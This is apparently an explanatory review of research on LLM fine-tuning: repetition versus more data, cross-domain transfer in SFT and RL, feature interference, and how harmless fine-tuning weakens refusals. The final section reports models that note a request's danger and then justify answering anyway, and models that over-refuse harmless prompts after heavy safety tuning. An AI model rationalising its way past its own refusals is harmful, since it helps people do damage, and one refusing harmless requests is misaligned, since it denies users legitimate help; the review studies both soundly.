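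The first thousand examples accounted for 6.5 of the 9.1 points gained. The remaining 8,625 added about 0.8 points per doubling, which is close to the sampling error of a single score on this test. As the researchers say, the curve doesn't flatten completely, but each further point takes many more examples. Changing the teacher, the model that writes the answers, made a bigger difference than adding those 8,625 examples. When Kimi K3 answered the same questions in place of Qwen3.8, the trained model scored 19.7, 3.1 points lower.

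Both curves have the same weakness as the 2023 experiment, since training on more data also meant more updates. In the context experiment, training ran for three epochs on every subset in batches of 32, so the model received about 94 updates with 1,000 examples and about 900 with the full set.

### Many passes over few examples

Kopiczko and colleagues separated the effect of more examples from that of longer training by holding the number of updates fixed. They took three models that had only been pretrained, or pretrained and midtrained, and fine-tuned them on long chains of thought sampled from Olmo 3's SFT data. The training sets ranged from 200 to 51,200 examples, and each larger set contained the smaller ones. Each run started from the original model.

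The first number in each cell is the average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA after 51,200 updates. The second is *token accuracy*, the percentage of tokens in the training responses that match the model's top prediction.

| Passes | Examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 / 75.7 | 15.0 / 76.6 | 8.4 / 76.6 |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6 / 78.8 | 18.9 / 79.4 | 16.2 / 81.5 |
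| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 / 84.1 | 25.4 / 84.2 | 21.8 / 88.5 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 / 92.2 | 33.4 / 91.6 | 29.1 / 96.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 / 98.0 | 37.6 / 97.7 | 25.7 / 99.9 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 / 100.0 | 36.2 / 100.0 | 22.9 / 100.0 |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9 / 100.0 | 34.4 / 100.0 | 18.7 / 100.0 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 / 100.0 | 30.4 / 100.0 | 12.4 / 100.0 |

Olmo 3 7B scored 39% after 32 passes over 1,600 examples and 17% after one pass over 51,200. It did as well with 400 examples as with 3,200. If anything, the comparison favored the single pass, because the researchers chose each model's learning rate by testing single passes over the largest set.

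Gains ended at about the time the model had memorized its training responses. Token accuracy on those responses depended almost entirely on the number of passes through the data. After 16 passes it was nearly perfect, whether the set had 200 examples or 3,200. Developers can measure token accuracy during training without running a benchmark, so the researchers propose using it to decide when to stop adding passes.

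Loss on held-out examples, the usual signal for when to stop training, would have been misleading here. It rose with more training passes, which normally means overfitting, but benchmark accuracy improved. The table suggests stopping slightly before memorization is complete. Qwen3 8B did best when its token accuracy was 97.7% and Qwen3 4B when it was 96.1%, and both got worse after reaching 100%.

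Learning to finish its responses mattered for Olmo 3 7B on all three tests and explained nearly all of its gain on GPQA. The model finished only 24% of its responses within the 30,000-token limit after one pass, and 89% after 32 passes. On GPQA, after four passes over 12,800 examples, it finished 62% of its responses, and 46% of those were right.

Repetition barely changed accuracy among finished GPQA responses, but that comparison may understate its benefit. The one-pass model finished 244 of its 792 attempts, probably on the easier questions, while the 16-pass model finished 781. Comparing accuracy on the same questions would be fairer. The researchers also found that solutions with wrong final answers trained the model about as well as correct ones, which fits the idea that much of what it learned was how to carry out and finish a long response.

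Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, peaked at 29.1% after eight passes, then fell to 12.4% after 128, not far above its one-pass score. It also memorized the data fastest. Qwen3 8B lost about seven points after its peak, while Olmo 3 7B lost almost nothing. Model size can't be the whole explanation, since the 8B model declined more than the 7B model. One possible cause is Adam's rescaling, which can keep the weights moving even when the loss on memorized examples is close to zero. The 4B model also had a learning rate 50% higher than the others. Kopiczko and colleagues didn't identify the cause of either the gains or the decline, and they present the link between memorization and better scores as an open problem.

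### A fixed budget or a fixed dataset

O'Neill and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. They compared two passes over 5,000 examples with one pass over 10,000, and the single pass gave a lower held-out loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Held-out loss was lowest after about two passes and then rose. They therefore recommend adding new examples and stopping after about two passes.

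Much of this disagreement comes from what each team measured. In Kopiczko and colleagues' runs, held-out loss also rose with repetition, even though benchmark scores improved. In O'Neill and colleagues' runs, the scores that a language model gave for the trained task likewise held steady or rose through eight passes.

The two studies differ on the side effects of repetition. O'Neill and colleagues found that it damaged general instruction following. The IFEval score of Qwen3 8B, fully fine-tuned on customer-support data, fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight. Kopiczko and colleagues found less forgetting with repetition than with more data, but they measured it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. A model could keep its score on that test while losing the ability to write what a user asked for, so their finding doesn't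 cover instruction following.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, compared repetition with fresh data on a wider set of tests. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematical chains of thought for 640 updates in each of three ways:

| Training | Batch size | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20,000 examples, 1 pass | 32 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
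| About 2,500 examples, 8 passes | 32 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| About 20,000 examples, 8 passes | 256 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

With the same batch size, eight passes over an eighth of the data beat one pass over all of it by 13.7 points on AIME 2024 and 13.1 on GPQA. Instruction following did not get worse either, but the model's IFEval score was only 64.2 before fine-tuning, so it had less room to fall than O'Neill and colleagues' 8B model, which started at 78.

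In the third run, more distinct examples still helped when each was repeated eight times. That run scored 4.3 points higher on AIME 2024 and 3.4 higher on GPQA than the run with 2,500 examples. But its batches were eight times larger, so it processed eight times as many examples in the same number of updates. Some of the gain may come from that extra computation rather than from the variety of the data.

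These results apply to two different decisions. A developer with plenty of data who can run only 51,200 single-example updates must choose between using more examples and repeating fewer of them. For long chains of thought, repetition works much better. A developer who has 400 examples and can train on them for as long as needed may instead want to know whether to pay for 1,600. For that comparison, the number of passes should stay the same while the data grows.

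In a separate experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B for 16 passes on mathematics solutions written by Qwen3 8B. Increasing the number of examples from 400 to 1,600 raised average accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5%. When the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the solutions, the same increase raised accuracy only from 20.6% to 20.8%. More data therefore helped substantially only when the stronger model wrote the solutions. Neither result contradicts the advantage of repetition at a fixed training budget.

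The harm from many passes also depends on the learning rate. Ren and colleagues found that 16 passes kept scores stable or improved them when the rate decayed gradually, but hurt even mathematics when it stayed high throughout. In a single eight-pass run by O'Neill and colleagues, a constant rate left IFEval at 0.15, against 0.39 with decay. Some of the apparent damage from repeating data may therefore come from keeping the learning rate high for too long.

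### What s1 and LIMO took for granted

In early 2025, two projects extended the thousand-example claim from chat to mathematical reasoning. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning, chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. The model beat OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, by up to 27% on competition mathematics. *LIMO* (2025) also fine-tuned a model on a small, curated set of reasoning examples.

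According to Kopiczko and colleagues, s1 repeated its data for five epochs and LIMO for fifteen, but neither project studied the number of epochs. Some of the success that seemed to come from careful selection may therefore have come from repetition.

The s1 project also used *budget forcing* to control how long the model reasoned. If the reasoning runs past a limit, the software inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer. If the model tries to stop too early, the software adds the word "Wait" and the model continues, sometimes correcting a mistake. Budget forcing raised the AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57% without more training. Applying it to Kopiczko and colleagues' one-pass models would show how much of their shortfall came from weak reasoning and how much came only from failing to stop.

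*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the s1 result as evidence that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained weights. That is plausible, since a thousand solutions can't teach much algebra or number theory. The model must already know the relevant facts and techniques and be able to carry out each step. The examples can teach it to combine the steps into a long solution, check them and finish with an answer. s1 also started from a model that had been through post-training, which was further along than a base model.

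A better test is to give the same small set to models that know different amounts. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-Training*, did this with a thousand-example version of the s1 data and two larger mathematics sets, of 102,000 and 889,000 examples. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 73.8 over six mathematics benchmarks after training on the thousand examples, and 76.3 after training on the 889,000. Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 2.3 before training, averaged only 24.0 with the thousand examples and 67.1 with the 889,000.

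The same thousand examples came within 2.5 points of the largest set's score on one model and fell 43 points short on the other. The models differ in size and in what they learned in pretraining, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. It does show that a small dataset's success with one model is poor evidence that it will work with another. Similarly, the software-repair curve shows that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which already wrote good code, still needed tens of thousands of training samples to become a good agent.

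### More data before reinforcement learning

The SFT score isn't the final result if RL follows. Ding and colleagues asked whether a model fine-tuned on a thousand examples would gain as much from RL as one fine-tuned on many more. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's scores as RL computation increased, then estimated the score it would approach with unlimited computation. The gap between the SFT score and this limit is how much RL could improve the model, which they call plasticity.

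On Qwen2.5-7B, the thousand-example set reached an SFT score of 73.8 with about 1/30 of the computation that the 102,000-example set needed to reach the same score, and about 1/75 of what the 889,000-example set needed. But further training on the small set stopped helping, while the largest set kept improving the model and left an average headroom of 9.4 points, compared with 3.7 for the small set. The highest estimated ceiling, 85.7, came from training on the largest set until its held-out loss stopped falling. Switching to RL early lowered the ceiling to 81.1.

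Ding and colleagues conclude that scale mainly determines the final result and that "less is more" is wrong when RL follows SFT. However, the 102,000-example set left the same 3.7 points of headroom as the 1,000-example set, and only the largest set showed a benefit. The ceilings are also extrapolations, not scores that any model reached.

The results on Llama 3.2 3B are actual scores, after at most 200 RL steps:

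| SFT data | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | 24.0 | 24.9 |
| 102,000 examples | 53.2 | 55.1 |
| 889,000 examples | 67.1 | 70.1 |

RL raised the score slightly more for the model with more SFT data, but nearly all of the gap between the models was there before RL began. RL without any SFT left the score at 2.2. A model that almost never solves a problem gets almost no reward to learn from, so it first needs enough SFT to solve some problems.

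The context-learning experiment supports this last point. RL alone raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score from 13.7 to 16.9, while SFT followed by RL raised it to 24.6. But Wu and colleagues also found that RL can erase differences between SFT runs. Models trained on two different teachers' answers to the same questions scored 19.8 and 22.8 after SFT, and 24.5 and 24.6 after RL. This comparison doesn't directly test the amount of data, but it does mean that a lead of a few points after SFT may disappear after RL.

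## When training on one ability changes another

Fine-tuning on one domain also changes a model's abilities in domains the data doesn't cover. Ren and colleagues found that the effect of SFT depends heavily on how long training runs, what the responses contain and how capable the base model is. The common view in 2025 was instead that SFT improves the trained ability and leaves the others flat or worse, while gains from RL carry over better.

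### The dip and the recovery

Most of their runs used the schedule that did best in their repetition experiment, eight passes over 20,480 mathematics questions. Qwen3-32B wrote several solutions to each question, and the team kept one whose final answer a program had confirmed. This time they also tested Qwen3-14B-Base during training.

Stopping after one epoch reproduced the pessimistic view. AIME 2024 rose from 14.7 to 44.3, but LiveCodeBench gained only 4.7 points and GPQA 2.8, and IFEval lost 9.9. Longer training looked very different. These are averages of three runs:

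| Updates | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 40 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| 80 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 640 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

After 20 updates, the model had lost more than half its LiveCodeBench score and nearly half its IFEval score. By the end, it scored higher than the base model on every test in the table. Scores differed across the three runs by far less than the size of the dip, so the pattern isn't chance.

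The recovery is good evidence that the model had kept its ability to program, because the training set was all mathematics and 20 more updates on it could hardly have restored a lost coding ability. But the average LiveCodeBench response grew from about 800 tokens to 14,700 after 20 updates and 21,400 after 40. The limit was 32,768 tokens, so many responses probably reached it before they were finished. In one geometry problem that Ren and colleagues reproduce, the model after 40 updates writes repeatedly that its derivation is stuck, then hits the limit without answering. After 640 updates, it solves the problem a second way, finds the step where it went wrong and corrects it.

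The same dip occurred when the team trained the 14B model on 20,480 programming problems with long reasoning. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 37.5 to 16.2 after 40 updates, then climbed to 66.9. Code scores can therefore dip without any training on mathematics. The dip seems to happen when a model starts to imitate long reasoning before it can bring that reasoning to an end. After training, the code model also scored 60.3 on AIME 2024, close to the 66.0 of the model trained on mathematics.

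### Four sets of mathematics data

To find out which part of the data carried over, the researchers trained the 14B model on three other sets of about 20,000 examples. One kept the same questions and final explanations but removed the reasoning before them. Another paired the questions with human-written solutions from NuminaMath, which are short and sometimes skip steps. The last used Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 3, 5, 5 and 8. Qwen3-32B wrote these solutions, with long reasoning.

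| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long reasoning | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Reasoning removed | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

(The base model's GPQA score is 44.1 in this comparison and 41.8 in the one above, which gives some idea of the noise.)

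Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the benefit outside mathematics and nearly all of the gain on AIME. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning, because long solutions contain many more tokens and so give the model more to learn from in each update. But the amount of text alone doesn't easily explain the Countdown results. Countdown contains no algebra, geometry or science, yet training on it raised AIME 2024 scores by 27 points and GPQA scores by 9. These gains were about half those from the real mathematics data, and the gain on LiveCodeBench was about a third.

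Ren and colleagues conclude that the model learned procedures, such as checking a result and backtracking, and then applied them elsewhere. I would make a slightly weaker claim, because the AIME responses also grew from 3,900 to 9,300 tokens after Countdown training, and part of the transfer may be a tendency to work longer on each problem.

A researcher who trained only on the NuminaMath solutions would have concluded, in line with the older pessimistic view, that SFT doesn't generalize. The questions were the same, yet the LiveCodeBench score nearly halved and mathematics didn't improve. Response lengths suggest that the code score fell at least partly because the model didn't finish its answers. When the team repeated the run on Qwen3 8B, LiveCodeBench fell from 29.1 to 7.9 and the average response there grew from 1,500 to 13,800 tokens, even though responses to MATH problems shrank to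 under 600.

### Weaker base models

The same long-reasoning data did much less for smaller models. Each cell gives the score of the base model, then the score after training with the reasoning removed, then the score after training on long reasoning:

| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 5.7 / 5.7 / 5.0 | 9.1 / 8.6 / 7.0 | 14.3 / 27.1 / 9.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 11.0 / 11.7 / 30.7 | 20.6 / 22.0 / 24.4 | 14.6 / 38.2 / 37.9 |
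| Qwen3 8B | 12.0 / 13.3 / 47.7 | 29.1 / 31.8 / 31.0 | 37.5 / 45.1 / 48.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 14.7 / 17.0 / 66.0 | 37.5 / 40.3 / 55.1 | 41.8 / 48.3 / 63.3 |

GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guessed every time would score about 25%. The 1.7B and 4B base models scored about 14%, which means they often failed to give an answer the grader could read. Training on short solutions taught them to give readable answers. The 1.7B model then scored 27.1%, roughly the level of guessing, so the rise doesn't suggest that it learned any science.

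The runs with the reasoning removed are therefore a useful control for format. Compared with them, long reasoning raised GPQA scores by 15 points for the 14B model and 3.4 points for the 8B model, made no difference for the 4B model, and lowered the 1.7B model's score by 18 points. If the 4B model had been compared only with its base model, its 23-point gain would have looked like an improvement in scientific reasoning.

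The 1.7B model never got past the stage of long, unfinished responses. After 640 updates it still wrote about 28,000 tokens per GPQA question. On one number theory problem it found the right candidates early, then wrote dozens of times that it should check three of them, until it ran out of tokens. Ren and colleagues looked for what it had failed to learn by scoring 11 of the training solutions, about 122,000 tokens, with both the 1.7B and the 14B models. The 14B model's largest advantage was on words like "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which mark a change of direction in the reasoning. Ren and colleagues describe the 1.7B model's gains as marginal or negative on all benchmarks, which is too harsh, since its score rose from 22.0 to 33.7 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

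Size alone doesn't explain the results. InternLM2.5-20B has more weights than the largest Qwen3 model in the table, but its base version scored only 1.7 on AIME 2024. Training on long reasoning raised that to 16.7, while training on Countdown raised it to 2.3, a change within the noise. Procedures for searching and checking are of little use to a model that doesn't know enough mathematics to apply them. Long reasoning also lowered this model's IFEval score from 51.1 to 46.9, and that of IBM's Granite 4.1 8B from 55.2 to 42.3, so the recovery outside mathematics isn't guaranteed either.

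A model's limit can also change with its teacher, the model that writes its training solutions. Qwen3 8B gained only 1.9 points on LiveCodeBench after training on mathematics solutions from Qwen3-32B, but 13 points after training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. Ren and colleagues call the differences between the two teachers modest, which is fair for most tests but not for this one. Training on long mathematical reasoning also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, as the next section describes.

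### Reinforcement learning on one domain

Ren and colleagues also ran RL on the same mathematics questions for the same number of updates. The 14B model reached only 19.7 on AIME 2024, but its LiveCodeBench score still rose to 44.0 and its GPQA score to 51.2.

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) used RL to train the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The training data consisted of 10,000 competition-style problems and 10,000 Countdown problems for mathematics, 12,000 programming problems, and about 8,000 logic-grid and knights-and-knaves puzzles. In knights-and-knaves puzzles, some speakers always tell the truth and others always lie.

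These are the base model's averages after each kind of training, over three mathematics tests, two code tests and two puzzle tests:

| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 |
| Code | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 |
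| Puzzles and code | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 |

Mathematics training appears to improve puzzle solving and slightly hurt coding on average, but the individual test scores are less consistent. After training on the competition-style problems alone, the base model rose from 70.1 to 82.0 on HumanEval and fell from 64.8 to 39.2 on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. Both benchmarks test writing short Python functions, so it is hard to see why one score would rise while the other fell so far. After training on Countdown alone, the model's HumanEval score fell to 23.8.

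That last result is the opposite of Countdown's effect on the Qwen3 models under SFT. The two studies used different base models and different training signals. The SFT data showed the model thousands of long, varied solutions by a stronger model, whereas RL rewarded only a correct final equation, which a model can produce while drifting into a style that works poorly on other tasks. That would explain the contrast, though neither team tested it. The instruction-tuned model, which already had a settled way of answering, lost only 3 points on HumanEval after Countdown training.

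The gains on puzzles are also smaller than they first appear. Code training raised the base model's score on the logic-grid test from 0.3% to 31.2, about the 31.5 that the instruction-tuned model scored before any RL. A dozen hours of training on either code or mathematics was enough to fix the near-zero score, so the model had probably learned to answer in the required form. Knights-and-knaves puzzles give better evidence that training on one ability improves another. Mathematics training raised the instruction-tuned model's score on them from 10.1 to about 25, and code training raised it to 17.6. Puzzle training also helped mathematics, as RL on knights-and-knaves problems alone raised the base model's MATH-500 score from 56.4 to 68.4.

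Training on mathematics and puzzles together lowered the base model's code average by 22.6 points. Adding code data reversed most of that loss, bringing the average back to about 74 (calculated from the overall average Li and colleagues report). The mix of all three domains had the best overall average, 56.6, but it averaged only 49.7 on puzzles, against 62.0 for training on puzzles alone.

### Six domains in one mix

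Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared single-domain and mixed RL more directly in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They took 3,000 training examples from each of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will output) and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion weights on each set alone and on all 18,000 examples together.

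The plain mix matched single-domain training on each test and sometimes beat it. This is encouraging, but as in the 2023 experiment, mixing added data without removing any, so the result doesn't show how a developer should divide a fixed amount of training data.

Small losses are also hard to see because of how the team measured them. Each test used at most 200 questions, usually with a single attempt, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points near a score of 50%. The team also kept the checkpoint from each run with the best average over 13 tests, so if a run began to damage other abilities late in training, they would have judged it on an earlier, less damaged checkpoint.

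Performance on mathematics, code and science improved after training on almost any domain, while performance on logic, simulation and tables improved mainly after training on the same domain. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base models' pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so RL on any domain can bring out those abilities. Training on other domains raised scores much more on the easier mathematics and code tests than on AIME and LiveCodeBench.

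Their tests with repeated attempts partly support this reading. The share of problems a model solves at least once in many tries roughly measures what it can do at all, rather than what it does reliably. On AIME, the 7B model without RL caught up with the RL-trained one at 64 tries, so RL had mostly made existing ability more reliable. On logic-grid puzzles, the RL-trained model stayed ahead, which looks more like a new skill.

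Harder data made the trade-off sharper. After 200 steps of RL on mathematics problems filtered for difficulty, the 7B model scored 21.7 on AIME 2024, against 15.8 with unfiltered problems. But it scored only 73.1 on HumanEval, against 82.3, a gap of about 15 problems out of 164. HumanEval accuracy collapsed after roughly 100 steps of the filtered run, so the decline probably isn't noise. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, the harder of the two code tests, barely changed, which is odd if the model had really lost its skill at programming.

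### Lost ability or changed output

Li and colleagues ran the clearest test of this. During RL on knights-and-knaves problems, every prompt used the same wrapper, with instructions to put the reasoning and the answer inside separate tags. They then tested the trained models, with their weights unchanged, using the training wrapper, Qwen's usual wrapper, and no wrapper.

After puzzle training, the base model's coding score on MBPP depended heavily on the wrapper. It had scored 64.8 before training, and afterwards it scored 51.8 in the training wrapper, 64.4 in Qwen's and 3.0 with none. The instruction-tuned model's score on MATH-500 also varied, from 73.2 in the training wrapper to 1.8 in Qwen's. The base model's HumanEval score varied less. It fell from 70.1 to between 60 and 64 in all three conditions, so a few points of that drop may be a real loss of ability.

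Code training had a similar effect. The base model's MATH-500 score fell from 56.4 to 50.8 after RL on code, while the instruction-tuned model's rose from 69.0 to 72.0. Li and colleagues read the base model's responses and found that the rigid layout of the code data had carried over to other tasks, and that the grader often couldn't extract an answer.

Format conflict, including conflicts over length and stopping, explains more of these results than any other cause. It accounts for the early dip on code data, the GPQA scores below the level of guessing, and much of the decline after single-domain RL. It doesn't explain why long reasoning raised the 14B model's GPQA score by 15 points more than short answers did, which shared reasoning procedures explain better. The few results that might still reflect lost abilities are the lower IFEval scores of InternLM and Granite and the HumanEval decline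 after hard mathematics. Nobody has rerun those models in another wrapper or counted their unfinished responses, so it isn't clear that even these are lost abilities.

### Opposed gradients and feature interference

None of these experiments measured the angle between the gradients of two domains, so they don't properly test the gradient rule for transfer and interference. The rule can't explain the dip on code data, since a small gradient step on code data lowers the code loss by definition. The benchmark score fell anyway because it depends on a complete response, while the loss measures one token at a time. For the rule to explain the results on mathematics and code, the dot product of their gradients would have to change from negative in the first 20 updates to positive later in the run. That is possible, and computing both gradients at a few checkpoints would test it.

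Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, trace the damage to how a model stores information. They start from the *superposition* hypothesis: a model represents far more features (such as a topic, a grammatical role or an arithmetic operation) than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap slightly. If $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ its strength, the model's internal state is $h = \sum_i a_i f_i$, and reading off feature $i$ gives

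$$f_i \cdot h = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(f_i \cdot f_j)$$

The sum on the right is *feature interference*. In varied pretraining data, any two features are rarely active together, so the sum stays small and the model can use many nearly perpendicular directions. Data from a narrow domain repeatedly activate the same group of features together. Interference within the group then adds more to the loss, and when dimensions are scarce, merging the directions gives the lowest loss.

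Suppose training merges two perpendicular features, $f_a$ and $f_b$, into the direction halfway between them. An input that should activate only $f_a$ now produces $(f_a + f_b)/2$, which is half the correct signal plus an equal amount of a wrong one. If the wrong part favours a competing token strongly enough, the model predicts that token instead. In this theory, opposed gradients are a special case. When the gradients of two tasks have a negative dot product, a training step on one task rotates the other task's features back toward each other.

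The theory also implies that mixed-in data protect a feature only if at least one example activates it. For a feature that appears in one example in a million, a developer would need about three million random examples for a 95% chance of including it at least once. That bound applies to protecting everything the model knows. It is consistent with the 2023 finding that 508 replayed examples preserved much of a model's mathematical ability, because those examples were chosen to activate the relevant features.

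The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the derivation. Chen and colleagues designed a loss that penalizes a model when its preference for the correct token over its rivals drifts too far from the base model's. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding this penalty to training on GSM8K and a broad set of other tasks raised the average over 44 general benchmarks from 66.8 to 68.3. It also cut the number of cases where a rival token newly overtook the correct one from 2.3 million to 1.5 million. But the main accuracy tables compare remedies with one another and omit the original model, so they can't show how much general ability the model lost in training.

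The counts of overtaken tokens are also a poor guide to accuracy. After training on Code Alpaca, a method that randomly discards most of the weight changes had more newly overtaken tokens than any other method, yet its general accuracy, 65.6, was second only to that of the new loss. The counts don't add up either. For ordinary training on GSM8K, the starting total plus the new cases minus the repaired ones is about 15 million, but the reported total is 4.4 million. The columns may count different sets of rival tokens.

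The recovery that Ren and colleagues found is the hardest result to explain with this theory. Their data came from a single domain, so features should have merged further as training went on, and general ability should have kept falling. Instead, code, science and instruction following all improved between update 20 and update 640. The theory could still hold if long reasoning activates a much wider range of features than its subject suggests, since a solution that includes planning, doubts and checks is more varied text than a list of equations. Measuring the overlap between features at both points in the run would test this explanation.

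## What fine-tuning data does to refusals and factual accuracy

Developers want a model to refuse harmful requests and avoid making up facts. Tests of mathematics and code don't measure either behavior, and fine-tuning can weaken both even when every training example is harmless and correct.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Training Qwen3-14B-Base on long mathematical reasoning raised its scores in code and science, but the model also answered many more harmful requests. Ren and colleagues tested for harmful answers with HEx-PHI, a set of requests that a model should refuse. GPT-4.1 graded each response from 1 to 5, and the team counted only those graded 5, which fully carried out the request. They also used a simple rule-based detector to find responses in which the model notes a danger and then gives an innocent reason for answering anyway.

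| Training data | Harmful requests fully answered | Responses with such a justification |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Mathematics, reasoning removed | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 53.7% | 67.3% |

Both training sets had the same questions and final solutions, so the mathematics can't explain the 30-point gap. Greater competence could explain some of the rise, since a base model that gives a vague or broken answer doesn't score a 5. But the model trained without reasoning followed instructions slightly better than the one trained with it, and it answered far fewer harmful requests.

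Ren and colleagues suggest that long reasoning strengthens a habit of searching for a way around any obstacle, including the model's own refusal. Across the checkpoints of the long-reasoning run, the two rates in the table rose together (correlation 0.98). With the reasoning removed, the model still wrote justifications five times as often as the base model, but its rate of answering harmful requests was only 3 points higher. The justifying phrases therefore can't weaken refusals on their own. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) also reports weaker refusals after harmless reasoning training, and attributes them to models complying more in general and playing down the harm of a request in their reasoning.

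Most companies fine-tune a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, and for those models short general-purpose data is the bigger risk. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. Most runs used LoRA for 200 updates on 1,600 examples. In the seven models of ordinary design, the share of harmful requests answered rose by a median of 22 percentage points after training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with machine-written answers. The median rise was also 22 points after Dolly, another general set, and 15 points after Code Alpaca.

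Fine-tuning on math word problems (GSM8K) or medical exam questions (MedQA) had little effect on refusals. Llama 3.1 8B answered 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, at most 1.4% after fine-tuning on either of these datasets, and between 34% and 59% after fine-tuning on the three instruction datasets. One likely reason is that harmful requests look much more like Alpaca prompts than like word problems, so a model that learns to answer Alpaca prompts at once is more likely to do the same with harmful requests.

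The type of data doesn't reliably predict whether refusals will weaken, though. GSM8K raised OLMo 2 13B's rate by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that GSM8K also substantially weakened refusals in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though it left the Llama model unharmed in Cao and colleagues' runs. Longer or more aggressive training could explain the disagreement. Even with the same model and data, three runs with different random seeds differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Developers have to test refusals on each fine-tuned model, because a dataset that leaves refusals intact in one run may weaken them in another.

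### What the weakened model still distinguishes

As with the lower code scores after mathematics training, the model may have lost an ability or only changed its output. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, which are linear classifiers that take a model's internal state as input. They trained the probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original chat model, then applied them unchanged to all 138 fine-tuned versions.

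At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every model, including one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. But a few tokens later, just before the answer begins, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others.

The fine-tuned models still held the information that a request was harmful, but it was weaker at the point where the answer starts. A probe can't show whether a model uses the information it detects, so this doesn't prove that the weakening caused the models to refuse less. It does suggest that developers need to restore the model's response to harmful requests, not its ability to recognise them, and a small amount of data might be enough for that.

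### How many safety examples are enough

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, which had only been pretrained, on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction with a safe response, usually a refusal. When they used no safety examples, 44 of the model's first 50 responses to malicious instructions were unsafe.

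Harmfulness, as scored by a second model, began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, or 2.4% to 4.8% of the mix. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B gave similar results. Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I...") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") more often than models trained on safety examples phrased as instructions.

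With 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the mix, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?". Researchers call this *over-refusal*. Bianchi and colleagues suspect it happened because the safety data lacked similar harmless prompts, which would have taught the model to tell them apart from harmful ones.

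Adding 2,000 safety examples seemed to leave other abilities unaffected. The score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, was 77.2 without them and 77.1 with them. This is weak evidence about mathematics, code or long reasoning, which weren't tested.

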